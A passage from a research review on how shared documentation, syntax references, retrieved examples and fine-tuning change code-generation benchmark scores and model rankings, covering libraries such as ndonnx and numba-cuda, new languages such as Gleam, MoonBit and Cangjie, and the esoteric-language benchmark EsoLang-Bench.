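- **A combination of functions:** Asked to rescale each row of a table, a model used valid functions but passed an array of the wrong shape from one to the next, which led to an invalid division.
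- **The plan as a whole:** Asked to scale each row to a given mean, a model computed the row's sum and treated it as the mean.

Using a sum in place of a mean is a problem-solving error that documentation would not be expected to prevent. In calling `ndx.average`, the model failed to stay within the documentation provided. Both errors lower the score under oracle documentation.

Zhang and colleagues counted such errors for three of the smaller models. Without documentation, 26.3% of the models' library calls on NdonnxEval were to functions that do not exist. Oracle documentation reduced this to 1.6%, helped by a prompt stating that the listed functions were the only ones required. This suggests that the models invented functions mostly because they lacked information. Documentation was less effective at stopping the models from leaving out required functions. Even with the full list, they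 used an average of only 46.9% of them, up from 21.1%. A correct program can sometimes do without a listed function, but the low figure is consistent with the many failed tests.

### General CUDA knowledge in NumbaEval

NumbaEval is less of a test of an unknown library than its design suggests. In *Learning from Execution*, Qwen3-32B solved 52.94% of NumbaEval tasks without documentation, compared with 24.26% of NdonnxEval tasks. Adding the oracle documentation raised its NumbaEval score to 53.48%, a gain of one task out of 187. GLM-4-Plus's score rose from 52.41% to 56.68% with the same addition.

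Inspection showed that many task descriptions and pieces of starter code contain strong hints of CUDA programming, which has been common for years, so a larger model can recognize the hints and solve part of the benchmark from general CUDA knowledge without having seen this version of numba-cuda. A library's release date is therefore not enough to tell how much a model knows about it.

This affects how to interpret the gaps between models as well as the lifts from documentation. Qwen3-32B led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 26.8 points without documentation and by 26.1 with it. This stable gap is not enough to show that equal context has isolated a difference in programming skill, because the larger model's knowledge of CUDA is itself a form of prior exposure. The oracle documentation doesn't give the smaller model that knowledge, since it describes individual functions and doesn't explain how to program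 a graphics chip.

### Source code, usage examples and training

Documentation is only one way to tell a model about a library. Zhang and colleagues tested two models under three more conditions. In one, they added the source code of the required functions to the oracle documentation. In another, they replaced the documentation with four solved tasks that a search program picked for their similarity to the test task.

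The last condition, PriCoder, is a training method. A model reads descriptions of library functions and writes practice tasks with solutions, starting with simple tasks and then combining earlier ones. PriCoder discards any solution that has syntax errors, fails automatically generated tests or fails a review by a language model. It then fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The model gets no documentation at test time. The table shows pass@1 in percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's lead over LLaMA3.1-8B in points.

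| Condition | NdonnxEval, Qwen | NdonnxEval, LLaMA | Lead | NumbaEval, Qwen | NumbaEval, LLaMA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 23.37 | 15.86 | 7.5 | 16.04 | 8.13 | 7.9 |
| Oracle documentation | 52.60 | 30.36 | 22.2 | 24.97 | 13.10 | 11.9 |
| Oracle documentation and source code | 53.31 | 29.76 | 23.6 | 5.08 | 5.13 | −0.1 |
| Four retrieved examples | 41.89 | 22.13 | 19.8 | 30.96 | 17.17 | 13.8 |
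| PriCoder training | 47.99 | 32.31 | 15.7 | 35.61 | 23.58 | 12.0 |

Qwen's lead varies from zero to 24 points. On NdonnxEval, adding source code made little difference to either model. On NumbaEval, it cut both models' scores to about 5%, well below their scores with no help, so their tie there is close to a floor effect. Adding documentation can therefore lower scores, even when all of it concerns the right functions.

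Each of the two models wrote its own examples and training data, so those two rows compare ways of teaching a library more than they compare the models under equal conditions. Training beat the four retrieved examples in every case, and it beat oracle documentation in three of the four model-benchmark pairs in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in the same way. On NdonnxEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B led it by 14.6 points when both had oracle documentation. After training, both scored 48%, and when the trained models also received the documentation, Qwen led by only 1 point. Much of the original lead seems to have come from how well the models used unfamiliar documentation, since it disappeared once they had practiced with the library. On NumbaEval, however, Qwen's lead grew from 7.0 points with oracle documentation to 11.5 after training.

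### When the prompt contains the wrong pages

Outside the oracle condition, a search program has to find the right pages and often fails. The simplest search that Zhang and colleagues tried returned ten functions per task and found only 22.9% of the required ones on NdonnxEval and 3.9% on NumbaEval. The results of this search depend only on the task, so every model gets the same mixture of useful and useless pages.

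This mixture affected the models differently. On NdonnxEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 5.0 points higher than it did without documentation, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 5.4 points lower, and LLaMA3.1-8B hardly changed, so Qwen's lead over DeepSeek-Coder grew from 3.0 points to 13.4. That larger gap partly reflects how well each model ignores irrelevant text, rather than programming ability alone.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of distraction by adding retrieved numba-cuda pages to HumanEval problems, which need no library. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 85.4% to 59.0%, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 71.9% to 47.1%, and LLaMA3.1-8B from 64.8% to 46.6%. DeepSeek-Coder's 7-point lead over LLaMA shrank to half a point, although the problems were the same. In one case, LLaMA3.1-8B wrote a GPU program to check whether a dictionary's keys were all upper case or all lower case.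 *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) cites similar findings for code from larger projects, where relevant files improve results and irrelevant ones can make them worse.

### Libraries that models know in several versions

A model has usually seen the function it needs from an established library, but in several incompatible versions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about 26 such libraries. Each problem names a library version released between 2014 and 2023, and most of them fall within the training period of the models tested. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini draws a chart with the plotting library Seaborn and sets the parameter `bw`, but the version named in the problem requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

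Five large models from 2025 appear in the results both with and without retrieved documentation.

| Model | No documentation | Retrieved documentation | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 10.0 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 6.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 8.8 |

The gains vary much less between models than on NdonnxEval, and the gap between the best and worst model barely changed, falling from 6.4 points to 6.1. GPT-4.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so their order is unreliable both with and without the documentation. The models had probably already seen most of the libraries, and the documentation may have mainly helped them distinguish between versions. The search also found only about half of the relevant pages, which limited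 how much any model could gain.

Smaller models may benefit less from this kind of help. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, built problems that specify versions for several libraries at once. Retrieved material raised LLaMA3.1-8B's score from 14.63% to 15.22%, or two more problems out of 335. In one failure, the task asked for skewness and kurtosis, and the model computed skewness twice. Wu and colleagues suspect that it followed the pattern in the retrieved text instead of the task. The experiment tested only one model, so it shows how the gain can be small but not how retrieval affects the gap between models.

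### Which parts of a documentation page help

A typical page for a library function contains a description, a list of parameters and an example. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed these parts one at a time. They used four less common Python libraries, with 1,017 suitable functions in total, and compared them with the popular data library Pandas. Without documentation, the four models in the main experiment solved 56% of the Pandas tasks on average, but 18% to 41% of the tasks for the less common libraries.

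Removing the example hurt results the most by far, while removing the parameter list slightly improved them. However, in these experiments the example in the documentation was the test task itself, so a model could copy the answer. The large effect of examples is therefore weak evidence that they teach a model how to use a function.

Chen, Chen and colleagues fixed this in a follow-up experiment on 133 functions of Ivy, a machine-learning library. The example on each function's documentation page differed from the test task. They also added a fifth model, R1-Qwen32B, which reasons at length before it answers. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved when given the page for the right function.

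| Model | No page | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Distance from best to worst | 17.3 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 |

The gap between the best and worst models was slightly larger with the full page than with no page. Deleting the page's one example reduced the gap to 6 points. The two strongest models' scores hardly changed, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 12 points and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite gained 10.5. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to account for differences between the example and the task, and copied the wrong usage. The sample is small, but a benchmark designer could widen or narrow the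 gap here by keeping or removing one example.

The study also introduced errors into the pages. When the researchers added a false prefix to the function names in the examples, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate fell by 37% on the less common libraries and by 1% on Pandas, relative to its results with correct pages. A likely explanation is that the model remembered the real Pandas names and used them despite the faulty page. Prior exposure to a library can thus help a model even when the documentation is in the prompt, because the model can correct mistakes in the page or fill in what it leaves out.

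### Separating reading from remembering

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, measure prior exposure more directly. Their benchmark asks questions about ten well-known Python projects, for example where a feature is implemented or how it works. Answering questions is a different task from writing code, but the design would carry over. Each model answers under three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** The model sees only the question, so it has to rely on memory.
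- **Code-only:** The model can search and read the project, from which a program has removed all comments, built-in descriptions and documentation files.
- **Documented:** The model can search and read the complete project.

The change in score from closed-book to code-only measures the effect of reading the code, and the change from code-only to documented measures the effect of adding documentation. A model can work out the answers to one set of 528 questions from the code, while the answers to another set of 100 depend on the documentation. GPT-5.4 grades each answer from 0 to 1, and no human graders checked its scores.

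On the questions that the code can answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.560 in the closed-book condition and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.442. Once both could read the code, they scored 0.891 and 0.892. Claude's lead came from what the models remembered. This result supports the case for equal context, and it is somewhat more convincing because Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the reference answers, which should have favored it.

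For another pair of models, the shared material uncovered a gap instead of erasing one. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro from memory, 0.482 to 0.442, but 0.120 lower when both read the code. Without the closed-book scores, a reader could not tell these two cases apart.

Documentation improved scores less than the code itself did. On questions that depend on documentation, the four models gained between 0.053 and 0.091. On the others, three models gained between 0.007 and 0.026, while Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 0.018, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Zhang, Qu and colleagues suggest that the documentation distracted Gemini from the code and used up its limited steps. The instructions may have contributed, because they told every model given documentation to search it first, even for questions that only the code could answer.

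## Experiments that compare worked examples with documentation

A manual states the rules of a language, and a worked example shows some of those rules in use. Many benchmarks that give every model the same context include both, so it is unclear how much each one helps and whether it helps every model equally. New programming languages with little public code allow a cleaner comparison, because models must learn most of the language from the prompt.

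### Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, used two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available that December. In July 2025, GitHub held about 2,900 Gleam projects and 400 MoonBit projects, compared with 21.5 million for Python. The researchers translated three benchmarks into both languages: 154 problems from HumanEval, 355 from MBPP (a collection of short Python exercises) and 227 from McEval-Hard, which they assembled from the hardest tasks in a multilingual benchmark. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

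They tested four models from 2024 and 2025. Without any added context, the models scored as follows on HumanEval (pass@1 in percent):

| Model | Python | Java | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.23 | 83.96 | 7.60 | 12.60 |
| o3-mini | 96.75 | 92.92 | 4.55 | 7.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89.61 | 83.31 | 6.49 | 11.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.03 | 77.66 | 4.55 | 7.27 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, was the best of the four in Python and Java but tied for last in Gleam. Syntax errors caused up to 90% of its failures in Gleam and about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the two new languages. Even the few successes are weak evidence that a model knew the language. For example, one MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube, and `return l * l * l;` works in both MoonBit and Java. On McEval-Hard, no model scored above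 1.1% in either new language.

Giagnorio and colleagues then added either worked examples or documentation as context. For the worked examples, a search program picked the five functions from public code that best matched the problem. For the documentation, GPT-4o-mini planned a solution and wrote a search query for each step, such as "How to sort a list?". A search program fetched five passages per query from the official documentation, and GPT-4o-mini summarized them. The tested models played no part in either search, so none could gain by searching better than the others. But the documentation condition depends on how well GPT-4o-mini plans and summarizes, and its queries may hint at a solution.

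Each model made ten attempts at every problem. With examples, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval in Gleam rose from 7.60% to 15.45%. The researchers checked such changes with McNemar's test, which uses only the attempts that succeeded under one condition and failed under the other. For GPT-4o, 8.56 times as many of these attempts succeeded with the examples as without them. The test treats all 1,540 attempts as independent, but ten attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

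Examples beat documentation in 7 of 12 comparisons for Gleam and 8 of 12 for MoonBit. They also reduced syntax errors by 15.36%, compared with 8.94% for documentation. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models learn an unfamiliar grammar better from code than from descriptions of it. That is plausible, but 15 wins out of 24 is close to an even split, and which kind of context worked better varied by model. The table shows pass@1 (in percent) for three of the models on McEval-Hard.

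| Model | Gleam, nothing added | Gleam, examples | Gleam, docs | MoonBit, nothing added | MoonBit, examples | MoonBit, docs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 8.06 | 6.12 |
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 12 | 9.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.81 | 7.05 |

The Gleam scores are too close to zero to draw much from. On MoonBit, the three models start within a quarter of a point of each other and then diverge. Examples raise GPT-4o's score by 7.2 points and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 4.9, while documentation raises them by 5.2 and 6.2, respectively. GPT-4o therefore scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder with examples and lower with documentation, though both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

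The ranking changed much more on the easier MoonBit problems. With five examples, o3-mini rose from 7.34% to 39% on HumanEval, moving from third place to first, and from 15.01% to 46% on MBPP, moving from last place to first. In Gleam, GPT-4o remained the strongest model overall. So o3-mini's lead in Python reappeared in MoonBit but not in Gleam, although it received five examples in both.

With examples in the prompt, about two-thirds of the OpenAI models' failures in MoonBit were programs that had valid syntax but behaved incorrectly. In Gleam, syntax errors still caused most of every model's failures. o3-mini seems to have learned enough MoonBit from the examples to apply its problem-solving skill, but not enough Gleam.

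### How much exposure the context replaced

Giagnorio and colleagues also trained some of the models on the two languages. Fine-tuning used functions paired with descriptions. Further pre-training continued a base model's training, using whole code files and the official documentation (28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit). The researchers first removed any matches to the benchmarks' problems from this material. Further pre-training adds knowledge of the language but produces a model that follows instructions poorly, so the researchers took the difference in weights between the ordinary base and instruction-following versions and added it to the newly trained model. The table gives McEval-Hard scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The models in the last two rows start from its base version.

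| What the model received | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40% | 0.88% |
| Five examples | 1.32% | 5.81% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.88% | 7.05% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.04% | 10.93% |
| Further pre-training | 12.47% | 25.86% |
| Further pre-training plus instruction-following | 26.08% | 32.60% |

The training data included the same official documentation that the search program drew on, so the training advantage cannot come only from facts missing from that documentation. It probably comes from quantity and practice, since further pre-training covered the whole manual and thousands of files of working code. The share of missing knowledge that a model gains from the prompt, *r* in the earlier formula, was low for these models. A model trained on Gleam would therefore have kept most of its advantage over one that was not, even if both had received the same pages.

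That advantage can outweigh a large difference in size. After further pre-training and the instruction-following repair, Qwen3-8B solved 51.88% of HumanEval in Gleam. Qwen3-32B, from the same family but with four times as many weights, solved 23.57% after fine-tuning. A reader who saw only those two scores might conclude that the smaller model was the better programmer.

The experiment used selected passages rather than a complete manual. Gleam's documentation is about 100,000 tokens, which many models can now read in a single prompt. Supplying all of it might have made up for more of the missing exposure.

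### A short syntax reference for Cangjie

In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a third option, a short summary of the grammar. They studied Cangjie, which appeared in 2024 as the native language for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks, of which 164 come from HumanEval and 84 ask for a whole class. The grammar summary is 2,146 tokens long and covers 20 topics, from loops to reserved words. One other condition supplies three retrieved passages of documentation, and another supplies three retrieved pieces of public Cangjie code. The models again date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers left out smaller models because those scored near zero in trial runs.

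| Model | Nothing added | Syntax reference | Retrieved docs | Retrieved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 50.4% | 26.2% | 33.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.3% | 40.7% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 39.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2.8% | 33.9% | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0% | 30.2% | 20.2% | 10.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 2.0% | 24.6% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Kimi-K2 led GPT-5 by 10.5 points with no added context. Adding the syntax reference raised GPT-5's score by 45.6 points and Kimi-K2's by 25.4, which put GPT-5 ahead by 9.7. Kimi-K2 had probably seen more Cangjie in training, and the reference made that matter less, as equal context is supposed to do.

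The other columns make it harder to say which ranking is the corrected one. Qwen3-235B beat DeepSeek-V3 by 9.3 points with the syntax reference but lost to it by 12.1 with retrieved documentation. This may be partly because each model chose its own search keywords, so the documentation was not strictly equal and DeepSeek-V3 may have found better pages. In the retrieved-code condition, the task description served as the query and every model got the same code. GPT-5 led DeepSeek-V3 by 23 points in that condition and by 6 with retrieved documentation.

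The Cangjie study agrees with the Gleam and MoonBit study on the comparison they share. Retrieved code beat retrieved documentation for four of the six models on Cangjie, much like the narrow advantage of examples in Gleam and MoonBit. The description of the language that beat examples by a wide margin on Cangjie was a syntax reference, written to cover the whole grammar and included in every prompt. Retrieved material was often irrelevant to the task. For a task that required slicing a string, the search returned pages about lists, and the model then called a `substring` function that Cangjie does not have.

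Each kind of context also removed different errors. With nothing added, 83.9% of failed programs contained syntax from another language, such as a Python-style `if` without parentheses. The syntax reference cut this share to 30.0%, while retrieved code left it at 56.6% and retrieved documentation at 60.9%. Library mistakes became the most common failure under the syntax reference, at 34.6%, because it covers the grammar but little of the standard library. With this reference, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the HumanEval tasks in one try and 96.3% in ten, so the reference contained enough information for most of these shorter tasks. Many of the single-try failures came from applying the rules unreliably.

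Cheng and colleagues also gave the models a correct Python solution to translate, alongside the syntax reference. With this addition, GPT-5's score on the HumanEval tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's rose from 42.7% to 48.8%, overtaking GPT-5's. Most of GPT-5's additional failures were programs that did not compile, which suggests that the Python code led it to use Python syntax.

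Gains are sometimes more even. In *MatClaw* (2026), retrieved code raised five models' scores by 8.7 to 13.4 points on questions about pymatgen, a Python library for materials science. The models already answered most of those questions correctly without help, so they had less to learn than models working in a new language.

### What a model takes from an example

Examples can help by supplying facts about a language or library, or by demonstrating a way to solve a problem. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these two kinds of help separately on four small or older models. It used 362 programming-contest problems from the site LeetCode, which require little beyond a language's standard features. It also used 1,427 tasks from the DevEval benchmark, which involve writing a missing function in a real Python project and often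 require other code from that project.

On the contest problems, showing the models five similar solved problems did not significantly improve any model's score, whichever search method picked them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did slightly worse with the examples, falling from 30.9% to between 26.8% and 28.2% in Python. The programs the models wrote with the examples were also no more similar to the retrieved solutions than those they wrote without them. The models apparently learned little about problem-solving methods from the examples, so there is no sign here that examples raise *q*, the skill term in the earlier formula.

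Code retrieved from the same project helped a great deal on the project tasks. With one search method, GPT-4o-mini rose from 14.9% to 37.9% and Qwen2.5-7B from 11.4% to 24.2%, which widened the gap between them from 3.4 points to 13.7. The useful content was mostly facts that a manual could state. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B left the prefix `urn:xmpp:caps#` off an identifier, but included it after seeing a retrieved test that showed the expected output.

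Li and colleagues confirmed this by adding such facts directly. They supplemented the weakest search method's results with one test and the names of the functions and variables in the reference solution. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 19.6% to 27.7% on the tasks they used for this check, and the other three models gained between 4 and 7 points. Stating which module each piece of code belonged to also helped every model. So for project tasks, examples and documentation partly serve the same purpose.

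The researchers next put the correct answer to each contest problem in the prompt and altered it in various ways. The table shows Python scores in percent. In the third column, names such as `var0` and `var1` replace the original variable names. In the last column, the program appears as a list of tokens without its usual layout.

| Model | No example | Correct answer | Meaningless variable names | List of tokens |
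|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.25 | 98.62 | 93.09 | 87.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.40 | 86.46 | 62.98 | 71.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.78 | 78.45 | 61.88 | 67.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.94 | 63.54 | 41.44 | 79.01 |

The spread between the best and worst models grew from 24 points to 35 when every prompt contained the answer. The template presented the material as other questions with similar algorithms, so a model had to recognize that one of them was the problem it was solving. How well models did this had little to do with how well they could solve the problem unaided. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B without the answer in the prompt, but 8 points lower with it.

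Renaming the variables lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by less than 6 points but lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by more than 20. Common but misleading names lowered scores even more than `var0` did. The token list lowered three models' scores by 11 to 15 points but raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's by 15, moving it from last place to second. Variable names and layout, which benchmark designers would normally regard as matters of style, changed both the gaps between models and their ranking.

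The 14-point gain on Pyth mentioned earlier comes from *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), which also tested models on Minipy, Rhokell and 0815, three other obscure languages. A model first writes solutions, people check them, and the correct ones go into later prompts as examples. This procedure also raised HumanEval scores in Minipy from 51% to 65%. DeepSeek wrote the Pyth examples. They came from the same benchmark as the test problems, so some of the gain on Pyth may be due to their close resemblance to those problems. By contrast, Sharma and Chopra found that examples added only 0.8 points on average in EsoLang-Bench, whose languages work very differently from Python.

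### Examples and reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends a plain description of the problem instead. A benchmark that puts the same examples in every prompt could therefore lower one model's score while raising another's.

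Poor examples might be the cause, since researchers wrote many standard ones for weaker models. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) tested this by giving five reasoning models detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to closely related problems. Accuracy fell for every model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One example lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%.

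Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. A model may treat a new problem as identical to a similar-looking example and copy the example's steps, or it may fail to carry over the method that would have helped. In one case, an example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each summed to about 18. The model used the same sums in a new problem about divisibility by 22, where they did not apply.

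Changing how the model uses the example can turn the loss into a gain. In a procedure called Insight-to-Solve, the model compares the example with the new problem, extracts a strategy, and then reasons without the example in view. With a round of self-correction added, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher on AIME than it did with no example. The original loss therefore does not prove that the examples were useless to the model.

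Examples that give only final answers may also lower scores by discouraging reasoning. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, found that three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but usually raised them on question answering and summarization. The mathematics and science examples showed no intermediate steps, and the researchers suspect that models copied this format and skipped their own reasoning. Extra text other than examples can also reduce reasoning. On 1,055 programming problems in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote nearly 3.6 times fewer reasoning tokens when the problem was part of a longer conversation.

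Examples can also lower the scores of models that answer without extended reasoning. In the puzzles of *Absurd World* (2026), examples reduced the accuracy of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did not use extended reasoning, fell further on one set of rules, from 89% to 67%. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that examples raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by 25 points on questions about generalizations that allow exceptions, but lowered the stronger Claude 3 Opus's score by 7. Opus had scored above 96% without examples, so it had almost no room to improve.

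Reasoning models also clearly benefit in some cases. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 itself improved from 76.77% to 91.29% with 30 examples when sorting Amazon reviews into five levels. In programming, o3-mini gained more than 30 points from examples on the easier MoonBit problems, and GPT-5 gained more from retrieved Cangjie code than the five other models tested. This is probably because these tasks required information the models lacked, such as a grammar or the boundary between two ratings, while a competition mathematics problem mostly requires reasoning the model can already do. If so, worked examples would be most likely to hurt a reasoning model's performance in a language it already knows well.

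## A benchmark that gives every model the same language manual

Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie are new languages, but their code looks much like that of older ones. EsoLang-Bench uses five languages that look very different from Python and gives every model the same manual for each. Sharma and Chopra infer from the low scores that there is a "hard ceiling" on what current models can reason through. Few benchmarks are this strict about giving models equal context, so EsoLang-Bench is a good case for checking what conclusions the design can support.

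### Five obscure languages

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and `>` and `<` move the pointer. Commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero. A comma reads one character of input, and a full stop prints one. The program `++>+++[<+>-]<` adds 2 and 3:

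| Commands | First cell | Second cell | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `++` | 2 | 0 | Add 1 twice |
| `>` | 2 | 0 | Move to the second cell |
| `+++` | 2 | 3 | Add 1 three times |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | 3 | 2 | Shift one unit to the first cell |
| `[<+>-]`, second pass | 4 | 1 | Shift another |
| `[<+>-]`, third pass | 5 | 0 | Shift the last one, which ends the loop |
| `<` | 5 | 0 | Return to the first cell, which holds the answer |

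Printing the answer takes more work, because Brainfuck treats the number in a cell as a character code. The code for the digit 5 is 53, so the program must add 48 to an answer of 5 before printing it. An answer of 12 has two digits, which the program must work out with further loops.

One of the benchmark's easiest problems is to read two integers and print their sum. A frontier model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which uses the same loop as above. Given the input "5 7", this program adds the character codes for "5" (53) and the space after it (32), then prints the character with code 85, the letter U. The tests also include negative numbers and 999 + 1, which is too large for one cell. Sharma and Chopra found that reading and printing decimal numbers caused most of the Brainfuck failures on easy problems.

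The other four languages are awkward in different ways:

- **Befunge-98:** The program is a two-dimensional grid of characters, and execution can move through it in four directions. Values sit on a stack, where the last one in is the first one out, so a program that prints "Hello World!" stores the text backward.
- **Whitespace:** This language also uses a stack, but its commands consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
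- **Unlambda:** There are no variables. A program can only apply functions to other functions, and it must build even its numbers that way.
- **Shakespeare:** The program is a play whose characters act as variables. Flattering adjectives contribute positive values and insulting ones negative values.

All five languages are Turing-complete, so they can in principle compute anything Python can. They differ from Python mainly in how hard they are to write and how little code exists for models to train on. On May 4, 2026, Sharma and Chopra counted the GitHub projects tagged with each language's name and found between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer than for Python. Whitespace had 125 projects. An earlier abstract of theirs gave the range as 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data, so these figures only roughly indicate how much of each language models have seen. Sharma and Chopra also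 argue that developers have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

### The problems, the manual and the examples

The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 in each of four difficulty tiers, and uses the same problems for all five languages. An Easy problem might be to reverse a string, a Medium one to compute the nth Fibonacci number, and a Hard one to check that brackets balance. One Extra-Hard problem is to find who remains after every *K*th person in a circle is removed in turn. Sharma and Chopra assigned the tiers from a language-independent outline of each solution before they ran any model. A program must pass six tests, and its output must match the expected text exactly.

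In a revised version of the paper from about May 2026, the models are GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. They all run through OpenRouter with the same temperature and 32,000-token limit, and they have no tools or web access. The basic prompt contains the manual and the problem description, while the tests stay hidden.

Each manual is about 80 to 140 lines long. It covers how the language stores data, what every command does, how input and output work, and which mistakes are common. The Brainfuck manual also contains four short programs, which print "Hello World", add two digits, print the numbers from 1 to 5, and compute a factorial. Some of its advice, such as setting a shorter time limit to expose an infinite loop, helps only a reader who can run code.

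The few-shot condition adds the same three solved Easy problems for every model. For Brainfuck, the solutions print "Hello World", echo a line of input and add two integers. Sharma and Chopra chose short programs that show how to read input, write output and use a simple condition or loop.

Sharma and Chopra call the basic condition zero-shot, but its manual already contains worked examples, so the few-shot condition measures only the effect of adding three more. Those three are also labeled with the numbers of problems in the benchmark. If the models saw the solutions to those problems and the problems still counted toward the score, a model could reach 3.75% by copying. The March 2026 version of the paper states that the examples don't reveal solutions to test problems, which is hard to reconcile with the later list.

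The March version also put the manual in every prompt, so models had equal context from the start. But its prompt template also included the tests' inputs and expected outputs, which the revision leaves out.

### What the models solved

In Python and JavaScript, the top models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, the best score for a model without an agent's tools was 11.2%, on Befunge-98, and no model solved anything above the Easy tier. The model that scored 11.2% received error messages from the interpreter and could revise its program up to five times. The best score with only the manual and examples was 8.8%.

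The Python and JavaScript scores are an important control because they cover the same 80 problems as the esoteric-language scores. They rule out the possibility that the top models did not know how to solve those problems. In an earlier abstract, Sharma and Chopra compared the esoteric-language results with scores of 85% to 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, which contain different problems.

The table shows how many of the 80 problems each model solved, first with the manual alone and then with the three added examples. It uses the model names from the March version.

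| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 → 3 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 → 3 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

It is not clear which models produced these numbers. The revision replaces GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking with newer models from the same developers, lowers the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2, and hides the tests. But it reports the same rise on Befunge-98 for OpenAI's model, the same best score of 11.2%, and the same p-values to three decimal places for two statistical comparisons. New runs with different models would almost certainly have changed some of these figures.

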